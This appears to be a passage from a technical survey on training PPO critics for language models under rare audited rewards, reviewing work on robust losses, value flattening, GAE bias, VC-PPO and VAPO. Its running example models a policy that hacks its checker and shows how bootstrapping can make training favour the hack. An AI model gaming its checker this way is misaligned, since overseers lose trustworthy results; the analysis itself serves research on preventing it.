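Engineers usually handle outliers by limiting their influence, and good theory supports this for rewards with such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) shows that ordinary TD learning can fail badly on such rewards, with errors that sometimes grow during training. The paper's version skips any update whose gradient exceeds a limit, and converges. In simulations with 256 states, it stayed accurate on the same sequences of states and rewards on which the ordinary method failed.

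Skipping large updates biases the estimate, but the limit rises during training, and the proof relies on the bias fading as it does. With finite variance, one of the paper's schedules sets the limit after t updates at √(ut), where u is at least the mean squared reward. That is 5.8 in the running example, so the limit would pass the size of a spike within about 430 updates, after which every spike would count in full. Audited rewards are not heavy-tailed in the paper's sense, since no value is below −49. When the variance is finite, the paper's guarantee only matches the known convergence rate for ordinary TD learning with bounded rewards. The theory therefore supports shielding the critic from spikes only at the very start of training.

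A fixed limit on each response's error never lets the bias fade. The Huber loss, a popular robust loss, amounts to the same thing. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold τ and linear beyond it, so no target can pull on the prediction with a force greater than τ. In the running example the prediction settles where the pull of the ordinary targets balances the capped pull of the spikes:

0.998 × (1 − V) = 0.002 × τ

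At τ = 1 this gives V = 0.998. Getting V = 0.9 would require τ = 49.9, the full size of the spike's error, and the loss would then be squared error. Minimizing absolute error gives the median of the targets, which is 1. The next table adds a state in which the response is certain to be a hack.

| Loss | Prediction at the start of a response | Prediction for a certain hack |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.90 | 0 |
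| Huber, τ = 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Huber, τ = 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |

Absolute error, in the last row, is the worst of these losses. At an audit rate of 2%, at most 2% of the targets in any state can be spikes, so the median target is the proxy reward even in states where the model always cheats. A critic trained with absolute error therefore learns to predict the proxy reward, and the audits have no effect on it. The Huber loss keeps states in the right order, but at τ = 1 it shrinks the corrections to about a fiftieth of their proper size.

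*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) avoids this problem by applying the Huber function to the expected error in each state rather than to each sample's error. If the critic can represent every state separately, squared, Huber and absolute error all have the same solution, the true expected return. The choice of loss affects only how a limited critic spreads its errors among states. In one test, where the critic could not tell two very different states apart, the squared-error solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber one. In another, where the starting state had a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, the Huber version did slightly better. Squared error did slightly better on ordinary random walks.

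Patterson and colleagues point out that common implementations put the Huber function inside the expectation, where it filters out the spikes. Putting it outside requires a second learned function that estimates the expected error in each state. With audited rewards, that function would have to learn from the same few spikes, so the method removes the bias of the robust loss but not the shortage of data.

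### Losing the capacity to learn

Long training on uninformative targets may leave a network less able to represent what the data support. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, define a network's capacity by how well it can fit new targets within a fixed training budget, starting from its current weights. They trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with arbitrary numerical labels, then replaced the labels thirty times. The error at the end of each round increased over successive rounds. They also took checkpoints of three Atari-playing agents and trained each on random new targets. Later checkpoints fit these targets modestly worse in most games.

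Sparse rewards had a more drastic effect. Lyle and colleagues measured how many independent directions the network's last hidden layer used to tell states apart, which they call the feature rank. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player hardly ever scores, the feature rank fell during training, and in one type of agent the layer's features collapsed almost completely. In Pong, where points are frequent, the rank did not steadily decline. One run on a version of Pong with fewer rewards made no progress until its features had recovered from a collapse.

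Their partial explanation comes from a simplified linear model with many output heads and rewards that are always zero. The model's features shrink to zero because that is an easy way to make every output zero. Audited rewards are nearly always 1, but a critic can produce the 1 with a single constant in its output layer, which leaves the rest of the network with a target of zero except when there is a spike. If their result extends to such critics, the danger would grow as training succeeds and spikes become rarer, falling to one in ten batches.

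This problem may be less severe in a language-model critic. The agents in these experiments were much smaller and learned by bootstrapping from their own predictions. Larger networks held up better, and on the digit task the largest ones, with about a million parameters for 1,000 images, got better at fitting new targets with practice. A critic initialized from a pretrained language model also starts with rich features. But size and pretraining don't guarantee that a network stays trainable. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that language models with too much supervised fine-tuning became hard to improve by reinforcement learning, because large gradients no longer moved their parameters effectively. That result concerns the policy, though, not a critic.

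Later work usually calls the effect plasticity loss, and its cause is still disputed. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that the damage is particularly severe when a network has to fit targets far from zero, and that in one popular robotics method the critic's plasticity matters more than the policy's. The average audited reward is only 0.9, so the finding about targets far from zero should not apply unless the trainer uses a different reward scale.

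*AltNet* defines a network as having lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than a freshly initialised one. A trainer could test for this by training a new critic on the same recent data. If the new critic predicts better than the old one, the old one has a problem that more audits won't fix. Lyle and colleagues' remedy is to add extra outputs to the network and train them to keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values. This helped considerably in Montezuma's Revenge but slowed learning in some other games.

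### Underfitting and overreaction

A critic can fit audited rewards badly in two opposite ways. It can underfit, predicting nearly the same value for every prompt regardless of the hack rate, or it can overreact to a single spike, treating it as strong evidence about the states where it happened.

The two-class example shows how far the critic's prediction should move after a spike. Suppose the critic is given the hack rates of the two classes but not the class of a new prompt, so its initial prediction is 0.9. The trainer then samples eight responses. If none has a spike, the probability that the prompt is in the 18% class falls from 50% to 49%, and the prediction should rise from 0.900 to 0.901. If one has a spike, that probability rises to 90%, and the prediction should drop by 0.06 to 0.84. This is about a hundredth of the drop to the eight rewards' average of −5.25.

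An underfitted critic doesn't distinguish between these prompts, so it is little more than a constant baseline, which with 2% audits is almost as good as a perfect one. An overreacting critic does more damage because its errors are large and last a long time. In the single-number example, the next 160 responses repaired most of the drop because every response updated the same prediction. When a network has learned to associate the spike with one prompt, only that prompt and similar ones can correct the error, and they may not appear again for many batches. Several passes over the same data make this worse. With the earlier step size of 0.01, four passes over one spike would lower the prompt's prediction by about 2 instead of 0.5, minus whatever the prompt's other responses restore.

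A lower learning rate or a tighter clip makes the critic overreact less, but also slows its learning of real differences between prompts. (*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics also tend to predict values that vary too little within each response, even without rare rewards.) The average loss is little help in choosing these settings because it depends mostly on how many spikes happen to be in the batch. One more spike in a batch of 512 raises the average loss by about 4.9, far more than perfect knowledge of the prompt classes could lower it.

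## Why language-model critics miss changes within a response

Critics for language models are often inaccurate even when every reward is 0 or 1. A response may run to thousands of tokens but gets only one score, at the end, and standard training makes that score the critic's target at every token. If a model writes 1,400 tokens of sound algebra, then drops a minus sign and gets the wrong answer, the target is 0 for every token, including the sound algebra. Other responses with similar beginnings score 1, and in principle the critic should learn the average, but in practice it often doesn't.

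With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token, so the advantages of neighbouring tokens differ by the change in the prediction. If the critic fails to detect changes within a response and its prediction stays constant, every token gets the same weight, as in GRPO, which doesn't need a second network.

### Checking critics against sampled continuations

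Because a language model can restart from any point in its own text, researchers can estimate the true value of a partial response by sampling many continuations and averaging their rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) did this with 256 continuations per reasoning step for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on competition mathematics. It counted an estimate as correct if it came within 0.05 of the 256-sample average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while averaging the rewards of a few fresh continuations scored between 70% and 90% throughout training.

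The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. For most of training, it was about as accurate as random guessing at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same state. Its error also grew towards the end of the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps are too varied for that.

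The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is normally a sign of a well-trained critic. Presumably value varied mostly between easy and hard problems, so a critic could score well by recognising hard problems and still be useless for choosing between two next steps. Most steps also hardly changed the chance of success, so the few that did had little effect on the average. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampled continuations, each iteration took longer, but the model reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for a small model and two thirds for the larger one.

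In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its responses, and checked the critic's predictions at about 5,000 intermediate states. They compared the critic with a simple baseline that predicts, at every token, the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem. On data the critic had not trained on, its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the baseline. Even on its training data, the critic's error fell only to 0.152, and its predictions stayed close to the group average.

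Those errors are somewhat inflated because each reference value came from only 20 continuations. But a crude lookup table did better, with an error of 0.136 using the same number of responses. It grouped responses by the numbers written so far and averaged the final rewards in each group. The responses therefore contained usable information about intermediate states that the critic had not learned.

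### Value flattening

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls this problem value flattening. The researchers took 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model during PPO training on mathematics and estimated the true value at 19 evenly spaced points in each. They started each estimate with 128 continuations and added 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval was within about ±0.04 or the total reached 256. The whole study therefore needed at least 155,000 continuations.

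The sampled values often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved, and sometimes moved the wrong way. This happened in correct and incorrect responses and at every stage of training. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with some of the same researchers, measured how often the critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, about as accurate as random guessing. In one response, the model correctly worked out that sin²x = 0 but then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992 at that step, while the critic predicted a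 rise of 0.036.

To test whether flattening is specific to language, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* also trained a critic on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into holes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the researchers enlarged the maze, the critic's value estimates became smoother across the grid and less accurate. But they kept the training settings fixed, and a larger maze may need more training, which may explain some of the effect.

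### How one outcome becomes thousands of targets

The study's explanation begins with the loss. Take a response with T tokens and final reward R, and let vₜ be the critic's prediction at token t and v̄ the average of those predictions. Each error splits into two parts, vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R). Squaring this and averaging over the tokens gives

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

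The cross term vanishes because the deviations from v̄ add up to zero. The first term on the right measures how far the average prediction is from the reward. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any change in them adds to the loss. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls this second term an implicit variance penalty.

Despite the penalty, flat predictions aren't optimal. Suppose a judge checks every response in the running example, and each hack starts cheating halfway through. The correct prediction is 0.9 during the first half of any response, then 1 for an honest response and 0 for a hack. The table averages the loss over honest responses and hacks.

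| Critic | (Mean prediction − reward)² | Variance within responses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 everywhere | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each training response's own outcome, memorised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct critic's variation adds 0.0225 to the loss but reduces the other term by three times as much, so with enough data it achieves the lower loss. But once the texts diverge, a critic can memorise the outcome of each training response. Its loss on those responses is lower still, and its predictions are nearly constant within each response.

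DeepMind ran into this kind of memorisation when it built the Go program AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a value network trained on every position of complete games memorised the games, because successive positions differed by a single stone and shared the same outcome. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games and trained on one position from each, which gave a training error of 0.226 and a test error of 0.234. Language-model trainers rarely have 30 million separate responses, let alone 30 million audited ones.

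The gradient of the loss shows why a single response gives so little guidance about its own tokens. Write Jₜ for the gradient of the prediction at token t with respect to the critic's weights, and J̄ for the average of these over the response. Then the gradient is

2(v̄ − R) J̄ + (2/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)(Jₜ − J̄)

The reward appears only in the first term, where it multiplies an average over all tokens. The second term contains no reward and pushes the critic's predictions closer together. The critic can learn that one state is better than another only by comparing responses that passed through different states and ended differently.

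Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly the same update. If the critic's last layer computes the prediction as a weighted sum of features hₜ, the gradient for those weights is 2(vₜ − R)hₜ. Adjacent states share all but one token, so their features, and therefore their gradients, are almost identical. The study found that these gradients stayed closely aligned throughout training, and that gradients were less similar for tokens further apart.

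This alignment makes the average gradient much longer. The average of 2,000 gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions has a length of about 0.02. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8 (a made-up figure), the average has a length of 0.89, about forty times as long. A batch of 512 responses with 2,000 tokens each gives the critic about a million targets, but they come from only 512 outcomes.

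### Training on three states per response

The study's remedy is to apply the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, plus a fourth at 95% for very long responses. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and policy training doesn't change. After subtracting each response's average, the squared error of the predictions fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Measuring at these points favours the new critic because it was trained there.

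The resulting policies were better too, especially the smaller one. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | PPO, three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

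Using three to eight states worked about equally well, but using 16 or 64 brought performance most of the way back to that of ordinary PPO. The extra point near the end raised the smaller model's math score from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

The study's results are more convincing than its explanation of them. Training the critic at three randomly chosen states gave a score of 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Apart from giving long responses less weight, a loss at random positions is on average the same as a loss at every token, so it has the same optimum and the same pressure towards flat predictions. This is consistent with the poor score, but it also means that using fewer tokens doesn't in itself remove the variance penalty. Redundancy between nearby states doesn't fully explain the results either, because three random states are seldom close together,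 and the smallest gap between them averages an eighth of the response. The fixed positions help for some reason that the study doesn't identify.

Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. Their critic produces one number per token and adds it to a running total, which it then converts into a probability of success. This follows from Bayes' rule. When the reward is 0 or 1, each token changes the log-odds of success by

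log [ Pr(token | success) / Pr(token | failure) ]

and these changes add up along the response. With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of clearly measurable changes right 53.9% of the time, against 51.1% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. That is still not far from a coin toss, yet average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion one.

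The size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline. For the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same seven benchmarks, ordinary PPO scored 37.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 48.5% in the study of value flattening, which used different training data. Wang and colleagues' improved version reached 45.9%, less than ordinary PPO scored in the other study.

### Critics that reason before they predict

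Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Bringing Value Models Back*. An ordinary critic reads a partial response and outputs a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Predicting whether a half-finished proof will work out may take more steps. They cite theoretical work showing that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, it is possible to construct decision problems whose values no fixed-depth network can compute. If this is the obstacle, making the critic larger won't help much, but having it write out its reasoning before it predicts a value might.

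One study trained critics to predict the values of a single frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary critics had about the same error at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied sharply between random seeds. A generative critic instead writes a short analysis of the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than the ordinary critic's at every size and fell as the critic grew.

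The next table shows how often each critic identified the best of several candidate next segments.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The generative critic's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on the training distribution and 49% lower on science questions from outside it. But reasoning ability alone was not enough. OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted for the same scores without further training, had a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 had little information about the policy that would finish the response.

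The gain in the final policy was small. One run with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% across three runs of VC-PPO, a PPO variant with a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.0% across three runs of GRPO. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration. The complexity-theory argument concerns worst cases and doesn't establish that ordinary mathematics problems are among them. Sparse supervision and running totals both improved critics that do no reasoning, so limited expressiveness can't be the whole problem.

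### An inference for audited rewards

None of these experiments used rare, large rewards, so what follows is inferred from their results and from the mathematics. Suppose an audit catches a 2,000-token hack in which the cheating starts halfway through. The critic's target is then −49 at every token. A critic that was already correct predicts 0.9 before the cheating and 0 after it starts, so its error is 49.9 at each token in the first half and 49 at each token in the second, and the half without cheating gets a slightly larger push.

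Over many batches, the small upward updates from ordinary targets of 1 balance the downward updates from the spike. But the upward updates come from hundreds of texts, while the spike's 2,000 gradients come from a single text and mostly point the same way. The spike's 2,000 targets therefore amount to only one piece of evidence, and the critic is likely to lower its predictions too far for anything that resembles the audited response, including that response's harmless opening.

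Length makes this worse. The usual critic loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a spike in an 8,000-token response has four times the weight of one in a 2,000-token response, although each comes from a single audit. Supervising three states per response would remove that difference, but it would not make the average push smaller, because the target would still be −49 at all three.

At a 2% audit rate, flat predictions alone would do little harm to the update, because nearly all the variance is audit noise. A drop in the predictions across the whole response is more harmful. If four passes over one spike lower the critic's predictions by 2 throughout similar responses, the mean squared difference between reward and baseline on those responses rises from 4.99 to 8.99.

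## How generalized advantage estimation spreads critic error

At λ = 1, errors in the critic only add noise to the policy update. But PPO usually uses λ = 0.95, where errors in the critic's predictions for later states also bias the update.

### The bias formula

GAE starts from the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's predictions before and after one token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

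Here rₜ is the reward for token t, V is the critic's prediction, and γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. After the last token there is no next state, so V(sₜ₊₁) counts as 0. If the predictions are right, δₜ equals the token's advantage on average. GAE adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains. At λ = 1 with no discount, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave the final reward minus V(sₜ).

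Now let the critic be wrong by e(s) in state s. Each later state's error enters the sum twice, first as the "next state" of one term, with weight γ(γλ)^l, and then as the "current state" of the following term, with weight −(γλ)^(l+1). Together these make γ(1−λ)(γλ)^l. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, go through the algebra term by term. The result is

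E[ Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ ] = A(sₜ, aₜ) − e(sₜ) + γ(1−λ) Σₗ (γλ)^l E[ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ]

where A is the true advantage and the sum runs over the remaining states of the response.

The term −e(sₜ) is the same whichever token the policy picks, so by the baseline lemma it drops out of the average update. The sum biases the average update because different tokens lead to different later states. This bias is zero if the critic is right in those states. It is also zero at λ = 1, however wrong the critic is, because the sum is multiplied by 1−λ.

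Su and colleagues also show that the error in the policy gradient is at most the product of the critic's largest error, a bound on the norm of the score vector, and a coefficient that depends on λ. With no discounting and 1,000 tokens, that coefficient is almost 1 at λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.99, and 0.63 at λ = 0.999. The bound assumes a fixed critic and fresh samples from the current policy, with no clipping or normalization of the advantages.

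A critic error can cause bias even if it is the same in every state, because responses differ in length. The estimate for a token that ends the response contains the real reward, while the estimate for a token that continues it contains predictions. In the running example, where the average reward is 0.9, a critic that predicts 1 everywhere makes continuing look better than stopping by up to 0.1. If a spike has pulled all its predictions down to 0.5, stopping looks better by up to 0.4.

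### How much of the final reward reaches an early token

A token k places before the end of the response gets the final reward with weight λ^k. The next table gives this weight for the first token.

| λ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

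At λ = 0.95, the weight on later TD errors halves about every 14 tokens. If an audit catches a 1,000-token hack, the correction of −50 lowers the first token's advantage by about 3 × 10⁻²¹, compared with 0.002 at λ = 0.99.

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens, which may be just a closing bracket and a summary. If the response was already a hack by then, those tokens had no effect on its true value, so their large negative advantages cancel on average but still add noise. The token that started the hack gets almost none of the penalty.

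Schulman and colleagues developed GAE on simulated robot tasks and found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because a reasonably accurate critic makes the bias from λ small. These tasks also give rewards along the way, whereas a language model usually gets its whole reward at the end.

### An example in which the update reverses

Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token response determines whether the model solves a task honestly or hacks its checker. The honest path legitimately passes 70% of the time, so its true value is 0.7, and the critic correctly predicts 0.7 along it. The hack always passes, but its true value is 0, so its average audited reward is also 0.

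The critic has been trained on few spikes and predicts 0.9 throughout the hack. This is plausible because, after 50 hacks of a new kind, there is still a 36% chance that no audit has caught one, in which case every hack has given the critic a target of 1.

If w is the weight of the final reward at the first token, the hack's average estimate, before the trainer subtracts V(sₜ), is

w × 0 + (1 − w) × 0.9

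The honest path's estimate is 0.7 at every λ. Suppose also that the policy hacks with probability 0.1 and, as in the one-token example, a single weight θ sets the log-odds of hacking. The expected update to θ from this token is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (the hack's estimate − 0.7).

| λ | Weight of the final reward | Hack's estimate | Honest estimate | Expected update to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.063 |
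| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.7 | −0.055 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.7 | −0.012 |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | 0.7 | +0.018 |
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 0.90 | 0.7 | +0.018 |

The update makes hacking less likely with λ = 1 but more likely with λ = 0.99 or 0.95, even though the reward is right on average. The update changes sign when w falls below 2/9, which happens at a λ of about 0.9985 for 1,000 tokens. For 8,000 tokens, λ would have to stay above 0.9998 for the update to keep making hacking less likely.

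The mistake can correct itself. More hacking produces more spikes, and once the critic's prediction for the hack falls below 0.7, the update points in the right direction at any λ. Distinguishing a value of 0 from 0.7 by two standard errors takes about 400 hacks, eight of them audited, or about eight batches at the running example's hack rate. This assumes the critic treats all 400 hacks as the same kind. If the policy keeps finding hacks that look new, the critic has to start learning again each time.

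An overreacting critic causes the opposite problem. If one spike has lowered the critic's predictions by 2 for every text that resembles the audited response, the honest path may appear to be worth −1.3. At λ = 1 this error would only add noise, but with heavy bootstrapping the policy learns to avoid honest work that looks like a hack.

### What remains of the unbiasedness claim

The audited reward was meant to leave the expected update unchanged, and for any given critic it does. GAE is linear in the reward, so auditing 2% of responses gives the same average update as auditing all of them. In the example, that average is +0.018 in both cases at λ = 0.95. The full audit would help only by giving the critic better targets.

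An unbiased reward gives an unbiased update if λ = 1, or if the critic is right about the states the policy is choosing between. When λ is low, audits affect the early tokens almost entirely through the critic, which learns slowly from rare, large rewards.

Collecting more data for each update reduces the noise but not the bias, as Wei and colleagues point out. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise because, even with unlimited samples, it can lead training to a solution that is not a local optimum.

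### Critic targets that contain the critic's own predictions

Bootstrapping can also corrupt the critic's training. Many implementations train the critic on the advantage estimate plus its old prediction, which with no discount works out as

target for sₜ = (1−λ) Σₗ λ^l V(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) + λ^(T−t) R

where T is the position of the last token and R is the final reward. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early state is essentially an average of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen states. In the hacking example that average is 0.9, even for a response whose audit returned −49. The critic therefore gets its own mistake back as a target.

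A large audited reward corrects the critic near the end of the response, and the correction can spread to earlier tokens as training continues. At λ = 0.95, it moves back about 20 tokens each time the critic fully fits its new targets, so it takes about 50 rounds to cross 1,000 tokens. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the same states recur in each round, and later responses rarely repeat them exactly.

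This problem is easy to miss because explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's performance, looks excellent. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. With λ = 0.99, the critic's explained variance against its bootstrapped targets quickly approached 1, while the policy's training remained unstable. The paper calls such targets self-referential because they contain the critic's old predictions, so the new critic can match them without predicting the reward. Training became steadier and faster when the critic was trained on the final reward alone and the policy kept λ = 0.99.

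Theory for simpler critics also favours a high λ. Tagorti and Scherrer (2018), in *Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)*, restate a classic result for critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. With unlimited data, the critic's error is at most

(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the smallest error that those features allow. Bertsekas (2015), in *Lambda-Policy Iteration*, gives a tighter bound of the same kind. The table shows both multipliers for γ = 0.99.

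| λ | Classic bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1 for any fixed λ below 1, so they give no guarantee for undiscounted training, although they don't prove that it fails. Bertsekas does cite examples in which a small λ made the bias very large.

The argument for a lower λ is that it reduces sampling noise. Tagorti and Scherrer prove a bound on the sampling error that grows with λ, and in their simulations on 1,000 random problems with 100 states each, the best λ rose towards 1 as the data increased. Audited rewards provide few informative samples, which suggests using a lower λ in the critic. But bootstrapping averages out noise in the final reward only where many responses pass through the same late states. This happens constantly in a problem with 100 states but hardly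 ever in long text, where the critic would have to generalise very well to get the same effect.

### VC-PPO: pretraining and separate λ

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) encountered both kinds of critic error when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long chains of reasoning (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*). With common PPO settings, the model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced both problems to the critic's starting weights and the decay of the reward signal.

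The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. Such a network tends to score unfinished responses lower the earlier they break off, so its predictions rise along the response regardless of content. Yuan and colleagues observe that the earliest tokens therefore get the largest undeserved advantages, and blame this for the short outputs. The bias formula suggests a more direct reason. If the critic undervalues unfinished text, any token that continues the response brings those low predictions into its advantage estimate, while the token that ends it does not, so stopping looks better than it is.

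VC-PPO first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, with the observed reward as the target. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the best version of VC-PPO 41.9%, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150.

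With the critic's λ fixed at 1, they also varied the policy's λ:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

This is the best evidence against setting λ = 1 everywhere. But a sweep like this leaves a large gap between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1. At 8,000 tokens, the first token's share of the final reward rises from 10⁻³⁵ at λ = 0.99 to 1 at λ = 1. Keeping 40% of the reward would take a λ of about 0.9999, which a sweep over 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 doesn't test.

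The variant of VC-PPO without separate λ scored 29.4%, the same as the λ = 1 run, and the two runs also match on two other reported measures. The variant probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the drop from 41.9% measures the benefit of bootstrapping in the policy update, not the harm of bootstrapped critic targets.

A value function used in the advantage adds no bias to the policy gradient if λ = 1 or the value function is correct. Yuan and colleagues state that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ, but the hacking example is a counterexample when λ < 1 and the critic is wrong. Their derivation correctly drops the subtracted prediction V(sₜ), but the remaining multi-step returns still contain predictions for later states.

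### VAPO: λ that depends on length

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently, as the table of weights showed. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept pretraining and separate λ, and let the policy's λ grow with the length L of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The paper sets α = 0.05, which makes λ 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. Its experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model, trained with one component removed at a time.

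| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| DAPO, a critic-free method | 50% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

The three losses add up to 91 points, far more than the 55-point gap between VAPO and ordinary PPO, so the components must depend on one another. For example, the other two changes accomplish little without a usable starting critic. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point loss from removing separate λ values to the decay of the reward signal, so this result is clearer evidence against bootstrapped critic targets than the matching comparison for VC-PPO.

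The formula makes the first token's share of the final reward about e^(−1/α), nearly independent of response length. For α = 0.05, that share is 2 × 10⁻⁹. VAPO therefore makes early tokens' reliance on the critic similar across response lengths but does not reduce it by much. Credit for the first half of a response still comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. VAPO worked well with a rule-based checker of final answers, which gave the critic a proper target for every response.

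Later papers used larger values of α. Wei and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. Qi and colleagues chose 0.4 after finding that training with a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but then lost accuracy on new ones, while training with λ = 1 avoided this decline but was slower. The next table applies these settings to the hacking example. Its last column gives the gradient variance from audit noise as a fraction of its value at λ = 1.

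| α | First token's share of the reward | Hack's estimate (honest: 0.7) | Expected update to θ | Audit noise remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.90 | +0.018 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | +0.018 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.83 | +0.011 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | +0.007 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.024 | 55% |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.063 | 100% |

The noise column assumes that all tokens have scores of similar length. The audit draw changes the advantage of a token k places from the end by λ^k times the same random amount, so the variance is proportional to the sum of λ^(2k) over the response.

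The first row has the least noise, but its update points the wrong way. Even α = 1.5 is a poor tradeoff here, because it weakens the update against hacking by 63% and reduces the standard deviation of the audit noise by only 26%. With a correct critic, every row would have an expected update of −0.063, and heavy bootstrapping would remove most of the audit noise without any bias.

### What the repairs do for audited rewards

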